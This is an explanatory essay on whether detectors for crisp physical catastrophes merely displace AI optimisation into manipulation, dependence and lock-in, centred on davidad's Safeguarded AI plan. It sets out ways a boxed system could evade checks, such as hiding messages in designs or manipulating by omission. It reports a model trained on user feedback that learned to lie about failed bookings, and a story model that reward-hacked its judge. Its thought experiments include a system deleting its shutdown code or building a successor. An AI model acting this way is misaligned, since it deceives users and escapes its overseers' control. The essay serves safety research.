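# Whether detectors for physical catastrophes lower AI risk or move it into manipulation, dependence and lock-in

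## Why blocking one harmful route may open another

A catastrophe detector is a test that blocks an AI system's action if it would cause a specified physical disaster, such as the release of a lethal pathogen. Some researchers propose guarding capable systems with a short list of these detectors and leaving softer harms, such as manipulation, unspecified for now. This is attractive because people can define a mass poisoning fairly exactly. The worry is that a system blocked from some routes to its aims will keep those aims and use the remaining routes, and that these will be harder to monitor.

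Suppose an AI system could reach some goal more easily if it controlled a region's electricity. Engineers foresee an attack on the grid, so they install safeguards that block any command to lock operators out, trip breakers without permission or damage transformers. The system then does things that the safeguards allow, all of which a good product would also do. It gives the operators better demand forecasts than their own, then advice on which plants to run, then a tool that carries out the advice at a click. The utility lets its old planning software lapse and stops hiring people who can balance the network by hand. Five years later, the operators can refuse the system's advice only by risking a blackout, and the system has roughly the control that an attack would have given it.

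The system in this story is an *optimiser*, which searches for the actions that score best by some criterion. A chess program is a simple example. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search favours high-scoring actions over ordinary ones, so a program that compares millions of moves exerts more than one that compares three. A *channel* is a kind of route an optimiser can take to its end, such as physical force or dependence. A *detector* can run on the world itself, like a sensor on a transformer, or on the predictions of a *world model*, a formal model that predicts what follows from the system's actions. With a good world model, a detector can stop an action before it happens. The grid's safeguards gave *partial coverage*, meaning that they caught some serious harms and left others untested.

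### Crisp catastrophes and diffuse harms

A *crisp catastrophe* is a disaster with a physical signature and a clear threshold, such as mass death from a released pathogen. A *diffuse harm* is damage spread over many acts, each minor or ambiguous. Three tests distinguish them: whether instruments could register the harm, whether it happens at a definite moment, and whether recognising it requires a value judgement. Some harms are crisp by one test and diffuse by another.

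| Harm | Physical signature | Threshold in time | Value judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death from a released pathogen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Destruction of grid transformers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow contamination of a water supply | Yes | No | Only to set the safe limit |
| Operators' dependence on an AI system | Faint | No | Yes |
| Manipulation of a voter | None of its own | Rarely | Yes |

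Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, calls a category value-laden if an agent needs a lot of information about human goals to identify it reliably. Its example is a cancer cure that must have no important side effects. A 5% rise in a thyroid hormone probably doesn't matter to the patient, while a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's mood does. Both are chemical changes, and even a perfect model of the chemistry would not identify which one to report.

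Manipulation is value-laden in this sense. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, so anyone applying the definition must decide what respect for autonomy requires. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so tools that monitor a model's outputs for manipulation rely on a disputed boundary.

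*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that defining manipulation as hidden influence is both too broad and too narrow. This definition is one way to avoid the value judgement, because whether influence is hidden seems to be a matter of fact. But someone must first decide what has to stay hidden. If it is how the influence arose, then any unlabelled persuasive text from an AI system would count as manipulation, however honest its content. The definition also misses other important forms of manipulation.

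Dependence can also arise without any hostile plan, and a detector that looks for malicious intent would then miss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for user engagement fostered psychological dependence as a side effect.

### Which concepts would a machine share with people?

There is also a theoretical reason to start with physical events. A *natural abstraction* is a concept that many different learners would form from the same world, because it compresses what they need for prediction. If "explosion" is one, an AI system's world model probably contains something close to it, and engineers can attach a detector to that. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when such sharing is guaranteed. It considers two learners that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain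 them with different internal variables. The first learner's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if the first learner's variable meets two conditions. Once its value is known, neither set of observations carries further information about the other, and either set alone is enough to work out the value. Temperature is the standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either chunk reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help predict the state of the other. A large explosion meets at least the second condition, since a seismometer, a satellite image and a hospital's admissions would each reveal it. "Undue influence" seems not to meet it, because a chat transcript and the customer's later purchase may fit honest advice just as well.

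That extension to explosions and influence is an analogy, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he traces the everyday idea of manipulation to intuitions about free will. If one person lies to another about what a button does, people attribute the button press to the liar's will. But the better a model predicts people, the more each of their desires turns out to have outside causes, and the less clear the distinction between advice and manipulation becomes. Even a true fact can change what someone wants. Byrnes grants that everyday physics is slightly wrong too, but many of its concepts correspond to rigorous ones, and he has found no such correspondence for manipulation.

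A commenter on the post gives a reason to expect that a working concept of non-manipulation exists. A general intelligence that splits problems into subproblems must somehow keep its parts from overwriting one another's goals, so it may need such a concept for its own internal use. The commenter admits that this reasoning doesn't help identify what the concept would be.

Others doubt that even the physical concepts come from the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners themselves. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes the middle position that learners under similar pressures in similar environments end up with similar concepts. It expects them to converge very reliably on "bodies in space", while convergence on "good" may be much more fragile. It also points out that image classifiers agree with people about ordinary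 photographs of apples, but a small amount of deliberate optimisation produces a picture that a person sees as an apple and the classifier labels a toaster. Similarly, even a detector with a precise definition could work on ordinary actions and fail on actions that a strong search has selected.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Assume, though, that the detectors work perfectly on everything they cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, gave the main reason to expect trouble anyway in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. On round *i* a system maximises a utility function *U<sub>i</sub>*, a rule that scores outcomes, and its best available plan is *X<sub>i</sub>*, which its programmers dislike. They add a penalty *P<sub>i</sub>* that is meant to exclude such plans:

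*U<sub>i+1</sub>* = *U<sub>i</sub>* + *P<sub>i</sub>*

The behaviour now looks acceptable. As the system becomes more capable, new plans become available to it. The best of them, *X<sub>i+1</sub>*, closely resembles *X<sub>i</sub>*, changed just enough to avoid the penalty. The programmers then write *P<sub>i+1</sub>*, and the process repeats.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As its abilities grow, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, then to a new drug the programmers haven't listed. When they ban the forcible use of any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, and when they ban machines, it plans to pay people to do it. When they ban involuntary drugging by anyone, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade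 people to take heroin voluntarily. In this thought experiment, increasingly general bans on force lead the system to use persuasion, while its goal stays the same.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, points out in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the banned behaviour probably scored well, since the system was attempting it, so behaviours close to it are likely to score well too. A substitute only has to be close in what it achieves, because the search ranks plans by score and not by how similar they look. That is why helpful forecasts could replace sabotage in the grid case.

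Yudkowsky lists three preconditions, and the argument lapses without them.

- **A consequentialist search.** The system must choose actions for what they lead to, or run some other search in which the criterion that promoted the blocked action can promote a similar one.
- **A rich domain.** There must be too many neighbouring options for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If a rule forbids the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is a centre square under another description. A power grid with its staff, suppliers and regulators offers no such check.
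- **No complete specification of value.** Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact test for a won game, so its programmers need no endless list of patches to define success. No one has an equivalent test for a good outcome in the world.

There is a little evidence from outside thought experiments. Yudkowsky cites human law, where people usually respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to a similar one that barely obeys the letter of the rule. He concedes that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a case involving a real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which helped him design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules kept some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics led to the use of warships as tenders, which then swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers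 made this swap slower from 1982. Lenat said their changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and that in one new design a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not hold back the fleet.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's article that sensible designers would never build a system to maximise something minus a list of penalties, because such a design is plainly doomed. He saw the problem as a reason to reject that design and as little evidence against others. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought such systems would, including the ones trained on human approval that Christiano favoured. The same question matters for detectors, because a system that hardly searches will seldom find a substitute for a blocked route, while a strong planner with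 detectors around it is close to the design that Christiano called doomed.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple fixes would only make it reappear somewhere else. The entry gives two sources of this resistance. The first is that some steps, such as staying switched on, serve almost any goal. For example, if programmers give a system a shutdown function, it deletes the code. If they penalise deletion, it arranges to reboot after the shutdown. If they penalise running after a shutdown, it builds a second system to carry on its work. The second source is that what people want is too complex for simple descriptions of good behaviour to capture.

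Detectors that cover only some harms face both problems. Control over electricity is useful for almost any goal, so an AI would still have reason to seek it even if a ban on sabotage worked perfectly. If it sought that control by making people dependent on it instead, engineers would have to describe that harm too. Whether dependence is harmful is a question of values, and simple descriptions miss harms of that kind.

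### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong suggested a way to end this cycle. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid blue vases, then red ones, and so on. Under his proposal, the robot would instead treat these prohibitions, or patches, as examples and infer the general rule, which is not to break vases. More ambitiously, a system might take a varied set of patches (don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey orders from drunk people) and infer a prohibition as different from them as the one on imprisoning small children. If that worked, detectors for clearly defined catastrophes could serve as examples from which the system learned to avoid diffuse harms as well.

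Armstrong doubted his own proposal. He asked whether a system could learn this much without just learning to "Manipulate the human". The patches all prevent harms, but they also all respond to people's objections, and a system could avoid objections by manipulating people. One commenter was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to settle on simple rules and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If a person gives reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the data is that reward comes from button presses. A later comment, apparently by Armstrong, disowns much of the post without giving a reason. The proposal is therefore best read as an open problem, and the feared failure is manipulation, which the detectors do not block.

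Partial coverage may still reduce total harm, because the substitute may be harder to carry out than the original, or far less harmful. Whether it does depends on two quantities. The *displacement share*, *s*, is the fraction of blocked harmful activity that reappears in an unguarded channel. The *harm ratio*, *r*, is the harm of a displaced act divided by the harm of the act that the detector blocked. For every unit of harm that the detectors prevent, *s* × *r* units come back, so partial coverage lowers total expected harm if *s* × *r* is below one, leaves it unchanged at one and raises it above one. If half of the activity reappears and each displaced act does a fifth of the damage, a tenth of the harm returns and the detectors still prevent the other nine-tenths. On the grid, *s* may be close to one. The value of *r* there depends on how the harm of a violent seizure that people could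 repair in months compares with that of *lock-in*, a state of power, belief or institutions that people can no longer practically reverse.

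## List what the detectors catch and what they miss

To estimate *s* and *r* for a real proposal, we first list the channels its detectors guard and the channels they leave open. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, published the most developed proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. It describes how people might get useful work out of an AI system they don't trust. Dalrymple later called the plan Safeguarded AI and led a programme of that name at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder.

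In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, davidad compares the untrusted system to uranium. Engineers keep it in a containment vessel, give it a well-defined problem and take out only a finished product, such as a piece of software, with a proof that the product meets stated criteria. People have to understand the criteria and the scientific model behind the proof, but not how the system found the product. Davidad expects the criteria and the model to be far simpler than the product. The proof doesn't cover anything the criteria leave out.

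### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts this plan and several related ones into a common framework called guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, so each catastrophe detector amounts to one clause of it. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Both results assume that the world model is right.

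One of their examples is a service that makes DNA to order. The specification rejects any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. For each order, an AI system has to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how the guarantee weakens if the world model may be wrong. Suppose a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, provably meets the specification in the model over *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *ε* is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Dependence builds up over a great many steps, while a single explosion may take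 few, so the guarantee against dependence would be weaker even if someone could write the specification.

Under the framework, the world model needs to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. This saves a lot of work, but it means a harm missing from the specification is probably missing from the world model too. For the power grid, nobody could add a test for operators' dependence later without first adding the operators' skills to the model.

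Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written tests for a few tractable properties are level 3, and comprehensive hand-written ones are level 6. They illustrate why the higher levels are hard with the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Forbidding only advice the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a measurable proxy for it could fail once a capable system optimises against it.

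They are also doubtful about modelling people, because a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would itself be a general AI system. Their alternative is *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists things a person might do and the verifier checks the specification against each one.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Davidad's bet is that safety needs much less than level 7. He calls this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, after the branch of ethics concerned with duties and prohibitions. It is about features of a *trajectory*, which is a finite history of the world as the world model describes it. The hypothesis is that some set of features *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>*k*</sub> meets four conditions:

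- People can understand the features.
- Each feature takes values in (−∞, 0], so it is either zero or negative.
- If all of them are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Technologies within reach of present science can, with high probability, bring all of them to 0.

One feature might be minus the number of people a released pathogen kills, so the best possible score is zero. For an initial period, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, davidad would score only the difference the system's own actions make. Otherwise, epidemics that would have happened anyway would presumably lower its score too.

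In his analogy, a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. The limit is easy to measure and doesn't depend on whether the music is any good, so it offers no protection against the lyrics.

More abstractly, he expects some property *Q* to lie between two extremes:

all principles that humanity's extrapolated values would endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ don't kill everyone

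Extrapolated values are, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A world that meets all the principles in these values has property *Q*, and in a world with property *Q* the system hasn't killed everyone. Neither implication holds in reverse. A system can satisfy *Q* and still violate any principle that *Q* leaves out, which may well include principles against manipulation and dependence.

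A few physical features might be enough for "existential safety" if the term means only that humanity survives. Many researchers also count a permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe, and on that definition the features would have to rule out lock-in as well. Davidad expected a time limit on the system to handle this. He suggested that the coalition in charge might set the limit at some number of decades, weighing the lock-in that could happen in that time against the time needed to solve alignment more fully. According to another account of the plan, the hope is for features that would keep people safe for a few weeks, and relying on them for decades could be risky. The length of the period matters for diffuse harms, because dependence that is trivial after a few weeks could become complete over decades.

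### Boundaries around persons

Davidad was optimistic largely because of work by the researchers Critch and Garrabrant on *boundaries* as a natural abstraction. A boundary separates the inside of something from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell. A formal version is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables between the inside and the outside. Once the values of these variables are known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. If every person has such a blanket in the world model, the specification can forbid the system from breaking through it.

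Davidad expected boundaries to cover violence and pandemics, because bullets and viruses both break through a boundary. Boundaries would not let the system cure cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary and a treatment would have to cross it. He accepted this limitation because he wanted to prevent disasters without first specifying much ethics.

Speech fits the scheme badly. A person's boundary has to let information in, and a spoken lie and a fire alarm both arrive as sound waves too weak to injure anyone. A rule about crossing the boundary must permit both or forbid both, unless it also refers to what the sound does inside the person's head.

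One critic of guaranteed safe AI thought a specification based on boundaries looked achievable but was clearly insufficient, because it can't allow the mental influences that people want while excluding the ones they don't. The critic asked what specification would let a person radically change their ideas without being driven insane, and suspected that finding an adequate one would be about as hard as specifying human values in full.

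### Can a specification exclude harmful persuasion?

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad's summary of his plan, made a similar objection using an extreme case in which persuasion by AI systems drives everyone effectively insane. A detector for this would have to recognise when an argument leads people to a conclusion that is wrong by actual human values or by sound philosophical reasoning. The commenter thought that specifying this one catastrophe might require a complete account of human values, or an answer to how philosophy should proceed.

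Davidad replied that his plan never asks people to judge such an argument. The boxed system may submit only proofs that a particular small policy network satisfies the agreed specification in the agreed world model, so it can't talk its reviewers into a worse specification. People decide on the specification beforehand, with help only from AI systems no smarter than humans. Those assistants could still be a weak point, because a system could be very persuasive without being smarter than people overall.

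The reply doesn't cover what the policy does after it leaves the box and acts among people. Davidad conceded that someone could misuse the method by giving the world model a detailed account of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could define harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. A manipulation detector might work that way, but it too would need a good model of how people respond to words, and a strong search with access to that model could use it to find words that persuade them.

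#### The penalty for leaving the status quo

*A list of core AI safety problems* combines two measures to keep the deployed policy away from propaganda. The first lowers a plan's score according to how far the world departs from the *status quo*, the trajectory on which no powerful AI system acts. Used alone, this would backfire, because a system that loses points whenever people behave unexpectedly has a reason to control them.

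The second measure is meant to remove that incentive. The world model allows for a wide range of human responses without assigning them probabilities, and the system has to plan for the worst of them. Davidad claims that the best way to limit the greatest possible divergence is then to leave people alone.

He gives no formula, but the reasoning can be made explicit. Let *h* be one possible way in which people respond to what they see and hear, and *H* the set of all the ways that the model allows. Let *τ*(*π*, *h*) be the trajectory under plan *π*, *τ*(0, *h*) the trajectory if the system does nothing, and *D* a measure of the distance between two trajectories. The penalty on the plan is

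max<sub>*h* ∈ *H*</sub> *D*(*τ*(*π*, *h*), *τ*(0, *h*))

If the plan changes nothing that people see or hear, they act as they would have without it, whichever *h* is true, so their behaviour adds nothing to the distance. But if *H* is wide enough, one new message from the plan makes the penalty large, because *H* will contain some *h* under which people respond to the message drastically.

On this reading, the measure discourages all influence, harmful or not, so the system has equally strong reasons not to spread propaganda and not to issue a flood warning. To give the warning a smaller penalty, someone would have to narrow *H* by stating which responses to which words are realistic. That requires the knowledge of human psychology that the uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

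Returning to the same weakness, the commenter said that the system must do many things to achieve its goals, each with unpredictable effects on the future, and asked what definition of divergence would permit those effects but still rule out propaganda. A supporter of the plan replied without offering a definition, suggesting that a system with worldwide backing might not need propaganda and that a time limit makes changes to people's values less likely. But the supporter admitted that some interference with values "will inevitably happen".

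Another commenter proposed a neater alternative, scoring the plan as though the irrelevant variables kept their status quo values, whatever actually happens to them. If human opinions are among those variables, the system gains nothing by changing them or holding them still, which would remove a motive for manipulation. It wouldn't prevent side effects, and the grid operators' skills would still fade if the system's forecasts were good enough.

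#### Systems that hardly speak

Davidad answered the critic of boundaries by proposing to restrict what the system may be used for. Until someone works out how to fully align AI with human values, he wrote, the most capable systems should have no mental influence on people except through achieving their agreed goals in the world. He set the threshold at level 4 of the AI Safety Levels, a scale from the AI company Anthropic. Dalrymple and colleagues describe level 4 and above as corresponding to human or superhuman intelligence. Davidad agreed with the critic that a general-purpose chatbot at level 4 probably can't be safe without full value alignment. He thought an acceptable system would be a team of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script.

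The script turns a question of values into a clear test, because a simple program can check whether a sentence is on an approved list. People still have to make the value judgement, but they make it once, in advance, about a fixed set of sentences that the system can't extend. The specification still doesn't define manipulation, but the channel closes because the system can say almost nothing.

Davidad thought world-changing economic growth was possible without general chatbots at this level. The plan's original purpose was to end the period in which someone else could build a catastrophically dangerous system, and he admitted that tasks like the solar panels might not be enough to do that.

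The critic replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly. Davidad had already named one way, hiding harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that passes every test. He proposed training the system to prefer simple designs and to choose evenly among equally simple ones, which should leave little room for a message. The critic pointed out that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out. The critic granted that this might be very hard to do without adding complexity, but said that systems this capable could do many very hard things.

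By 2026 davidad had a stricter answer, which he described on The Cognitive Revolution. He proposed giving the boxed system only problems with a unique solution. Engineers might ask for a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency, then add about 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, until the system can prove that only one design is best. The system then can't hide a message in its choice of design. He estimates that tasks of this sort generate 5–12% of GDP. The method would prevent hidden messages in those tasks, but it would not cover the other roughly nine-tenths of the economy.

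A looser rule from the same debates would cap the information that people receive. It assumes that any message of fewer than *N* bits is safe, limits each use of the system to one bit, and allows fewer than *N* uses. Choosing *N* takes some knowledge of psychology, though much less than building a full psychological model would.

Davidad also argues that supplying a unique answer gives the system no power, since it can only provide the answer or withhold it, and withholding does no harm. This seems right for the first design of a mask. The argument fails for an electricity grid whose operators can no longer balance the network by hand and need a new answer every few minutes. Even if every answer were unique and provably correct, the system would still have great power over the operators because it could stop answering.

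The critic also predicted that a sufficiently cautious specification would lead the system either to do nothing or to keep the world locked on whatever path it rated least harmful. Davidad called doing nothing the most likely failure. To guard against lock-in, he proposed penalizing the system for making any outcome more certain than its goal requires, and limiting the period that its score covers. The critic doubted that the penalty would help, because the specification leaves out much of what people care about, and people want many of those things to stay highly likely.

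### Eight harms and the specification

The table below applies the three tests for crisp harms to eight cases. "Caught" means that people could plausibly write the specification, assuming the verifier has an accurate enough world model, which nobody has yet. Davidad said on The Cognitive Revolution that the programme's work on world models was still almost entirely theory, with useful tools due at the end of 2027.

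| Harm | Physical signature | Clear threshold | Value judgement needed | Caught or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic from an engineered pathogen | Yes | Yes | No | Caught |
| Mass killing with autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Caught |
| Cyberattack that shuts down a power grid | Yes | Yes | No | Caught |
| Slow poisoning of a water supply | Yes | No | Only to set the limit | Caught once people set a limit |
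| Harmful message hidden in an engineering design | Faint | No | Yes | Missed, unless the design is the unique answer |
| Persuasion that drives people insane | Faint | No | Yes | Missed, unless the system can only use a script |
| Operators' dependence on an AI system | Faint | No | Yes | Missed |
| Gradual lock-in of institutions | None of its own | No | Yes | Missed, though a time limit may shorten it |

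The cyberattack row has the best practical support. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites an earlier project by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project's formally verified software components withstood sustained attack by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann's programme is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

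Even physical catastrophes can involve questions of value if the specification has to hold for all time. One commenter on davidad's plan imagined a future in which self-replicating machines take everything apart, record it in detail, and use the records in a complicated calculation. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of the calculation, which might contain people who have chosen to live as software. A specification that only has to hold for a few years can avoid the problem by forbidding all such outcomes, because people who want to become software can wait.

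Davidad's architecture also includes AI services that would search for requirements people forgot, by generating trajectories that satisfy every current requirement but that people would strongly disapprove of. This might work well for finding an overlooked poison. It would work poorly for finding manipulation if the world model is deliberately vague about human behaviour, because the trajectories wouldn't show how people changed their minds.

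Dependence is the hardest case for the proposal. The critics concentrated on persuasion, so davidad's replies did too. But a system could follow its script, stay in its box and give only provably correct answers while people forgot how to manage without it. Better guarantees might even speed this up, because people have more reason to rely on a system that comes with a proof.

### From gatekeeper to resilience

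The restrictions on speech had to apply to nearly every developer, since one company's scripted robots don't limit what another company's chatbot can say. The original ARIA thesis of early 2024 took this into account. As Ammann summarises it, the programme would show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, which would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

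ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme in 2025, and Davidad explained why in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay a team to develop specialised AI for its tools. He thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled that strand and broadened the toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. Davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

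ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the toolkit. Nora Ammann, who now leads the programme, says that in the 2026 thesis ARIA also stopped relying on the gatekeeper. She thinks timely international agreement on one has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The thesis includes a strand of social research on how institutions can adopt these tools without losing the channels through which people keep them broadly aligned with human interests. This concern is close to lock-in, but the thesis doesn't propose a formal test for it.

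Davidad has given up the original premise that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use his method or an equivalent. He still considers the method technically feasible, at least for narrow uses in which people can reliably audit the specification. But on The Cognitive Revolution he said a general slowdown no longer makes sense for the countries and companies involved. He pointed to a reported Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He thinks the effort is credible enough, whether or not it succeeds, to give China's leaders a reason to keep racing. He also said the perceived risk has fallen since about 2024, which further weakens the case for cooperation. He does think the United States and China could still agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations.

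He now expects rogue AI systems to appear, along with many well-aligned ones, and he wants the proof tools to help the aligned systems trust one another and defend against the rogue ones. Verification would still be useful for narrow physical projects. His example is a factory whose robots provably make only masks, so nobody has to worry that they are making drones.

Projects like this can protect people even if only some developers and operators adopt them, but a ban on highly capable general chatbots can't. In davidad's replies, that ban and scripted speech did the most to prevent the system from persuading people. The revised programme may therefore make it harder to cause cyberattacks and pandemics, but no harder to manipulate people or make them dependent on AI.

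## Work out what the system does once a route is blocked

To predict whether a system will switch to an unguarded channel, we need to know why it was taking the blocked action, not just which channels are unguarded. If the harm was a means to an end, and other channels serve the same end, the system has a reason to switch. If the harm was a side effect, or the system wasn't searching for harmful means, the block may remove the harm.

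### Means, side effects and accidents

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test that separates means from side effects. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended the payout. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

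The same test suggests what happens after a ban. If Bob can't start a fire, he still wants the money and might report a false burglary, but he has no reason to attack Alice's car with a hammer. Engineers could run a similar test in a power grid simulator by guaranteeing the AI system control of the electricity and watching whether it still made the operators dependent. If it stopped, dependence was a means to control, and blocking one way of creating dependence would lead the system to look for others.

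Side effects can move too. A factory banned from pouring waste into a river may burn it instead because incineration is cheap, and the smoke may do more or less harm than the waste did. This is not displacement in the full sense, which requires the harm to be useful. The search for an alternative doesn't favour the harm itself unless the goal competes for resources with something people value, a situation that theorems on incomplete objectives address.

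Some systems don't search for another route when one is blocked. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose because it misread a table is similar. If a filter stops the answer, the next attempt may also be wrong, but nothing steers it towards harm.

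Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged the user to call for help. Once the prompt added that an ambulance was coming, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it intended to get the user medical attention. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

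If the experimenter has changed anything else that matters to the system, a change in its behaviour isn't evidence that the earlier behaviour was a means to an end. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily.

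### Do present systems supply the pressure?

Language models may not pursue any end steadily enough for displacement to occur. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have to train language models to act as optimisers through *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. To see how far this training had succeeded, the researchers gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

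The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, whether on science questions, coding tasks or questions about AI safety. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, much of what a detector blocks will be accidental, and *s* will be low.

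This is a good reason not to assume that *s* is close to one, but it may not hold for long. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3), and much stronger ones have replaced them. They measured errors against known targets and didn't test what a model does after a ban. They also found that combining several attempts, or allowing a larger reasoning budget, made errors more consistent, and developers who want reliable agents will probably do both.

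The pressure can also come from the process that produces a model. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater rewired so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained model with frozen weights usually isn't an agent by their definition, while the training process is. It therefore matters where engineers put a detector. The weights don't adapt to a detector that only screens a frozen model's outputs, but if its results also feed into training, the training process will favour whatever earns reward and passes the detector.

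In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, which had already had safety training, to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

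Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about bookings, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Nobody had given it the goal of deceiving anyone. The reward favoured anything that kept users from hearing about the error, and the filter removed only one way of doing that. The users were simulated, and filtering often reduced harm in the other tasks, so the result doesn't provide a typical value of *s*. It does show that training can create pressure to switch to another route when one is blocked.

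Training can also spread a rewarded habit across a model's outputs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained to write stories for the approval of an automated judge came to put the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt. The same paper notes that asking a client several questions at once needn't damage a counselling session, but becomes a problem when it appears everywhere. A habit that made users slightly more dependent could spread in the same way.

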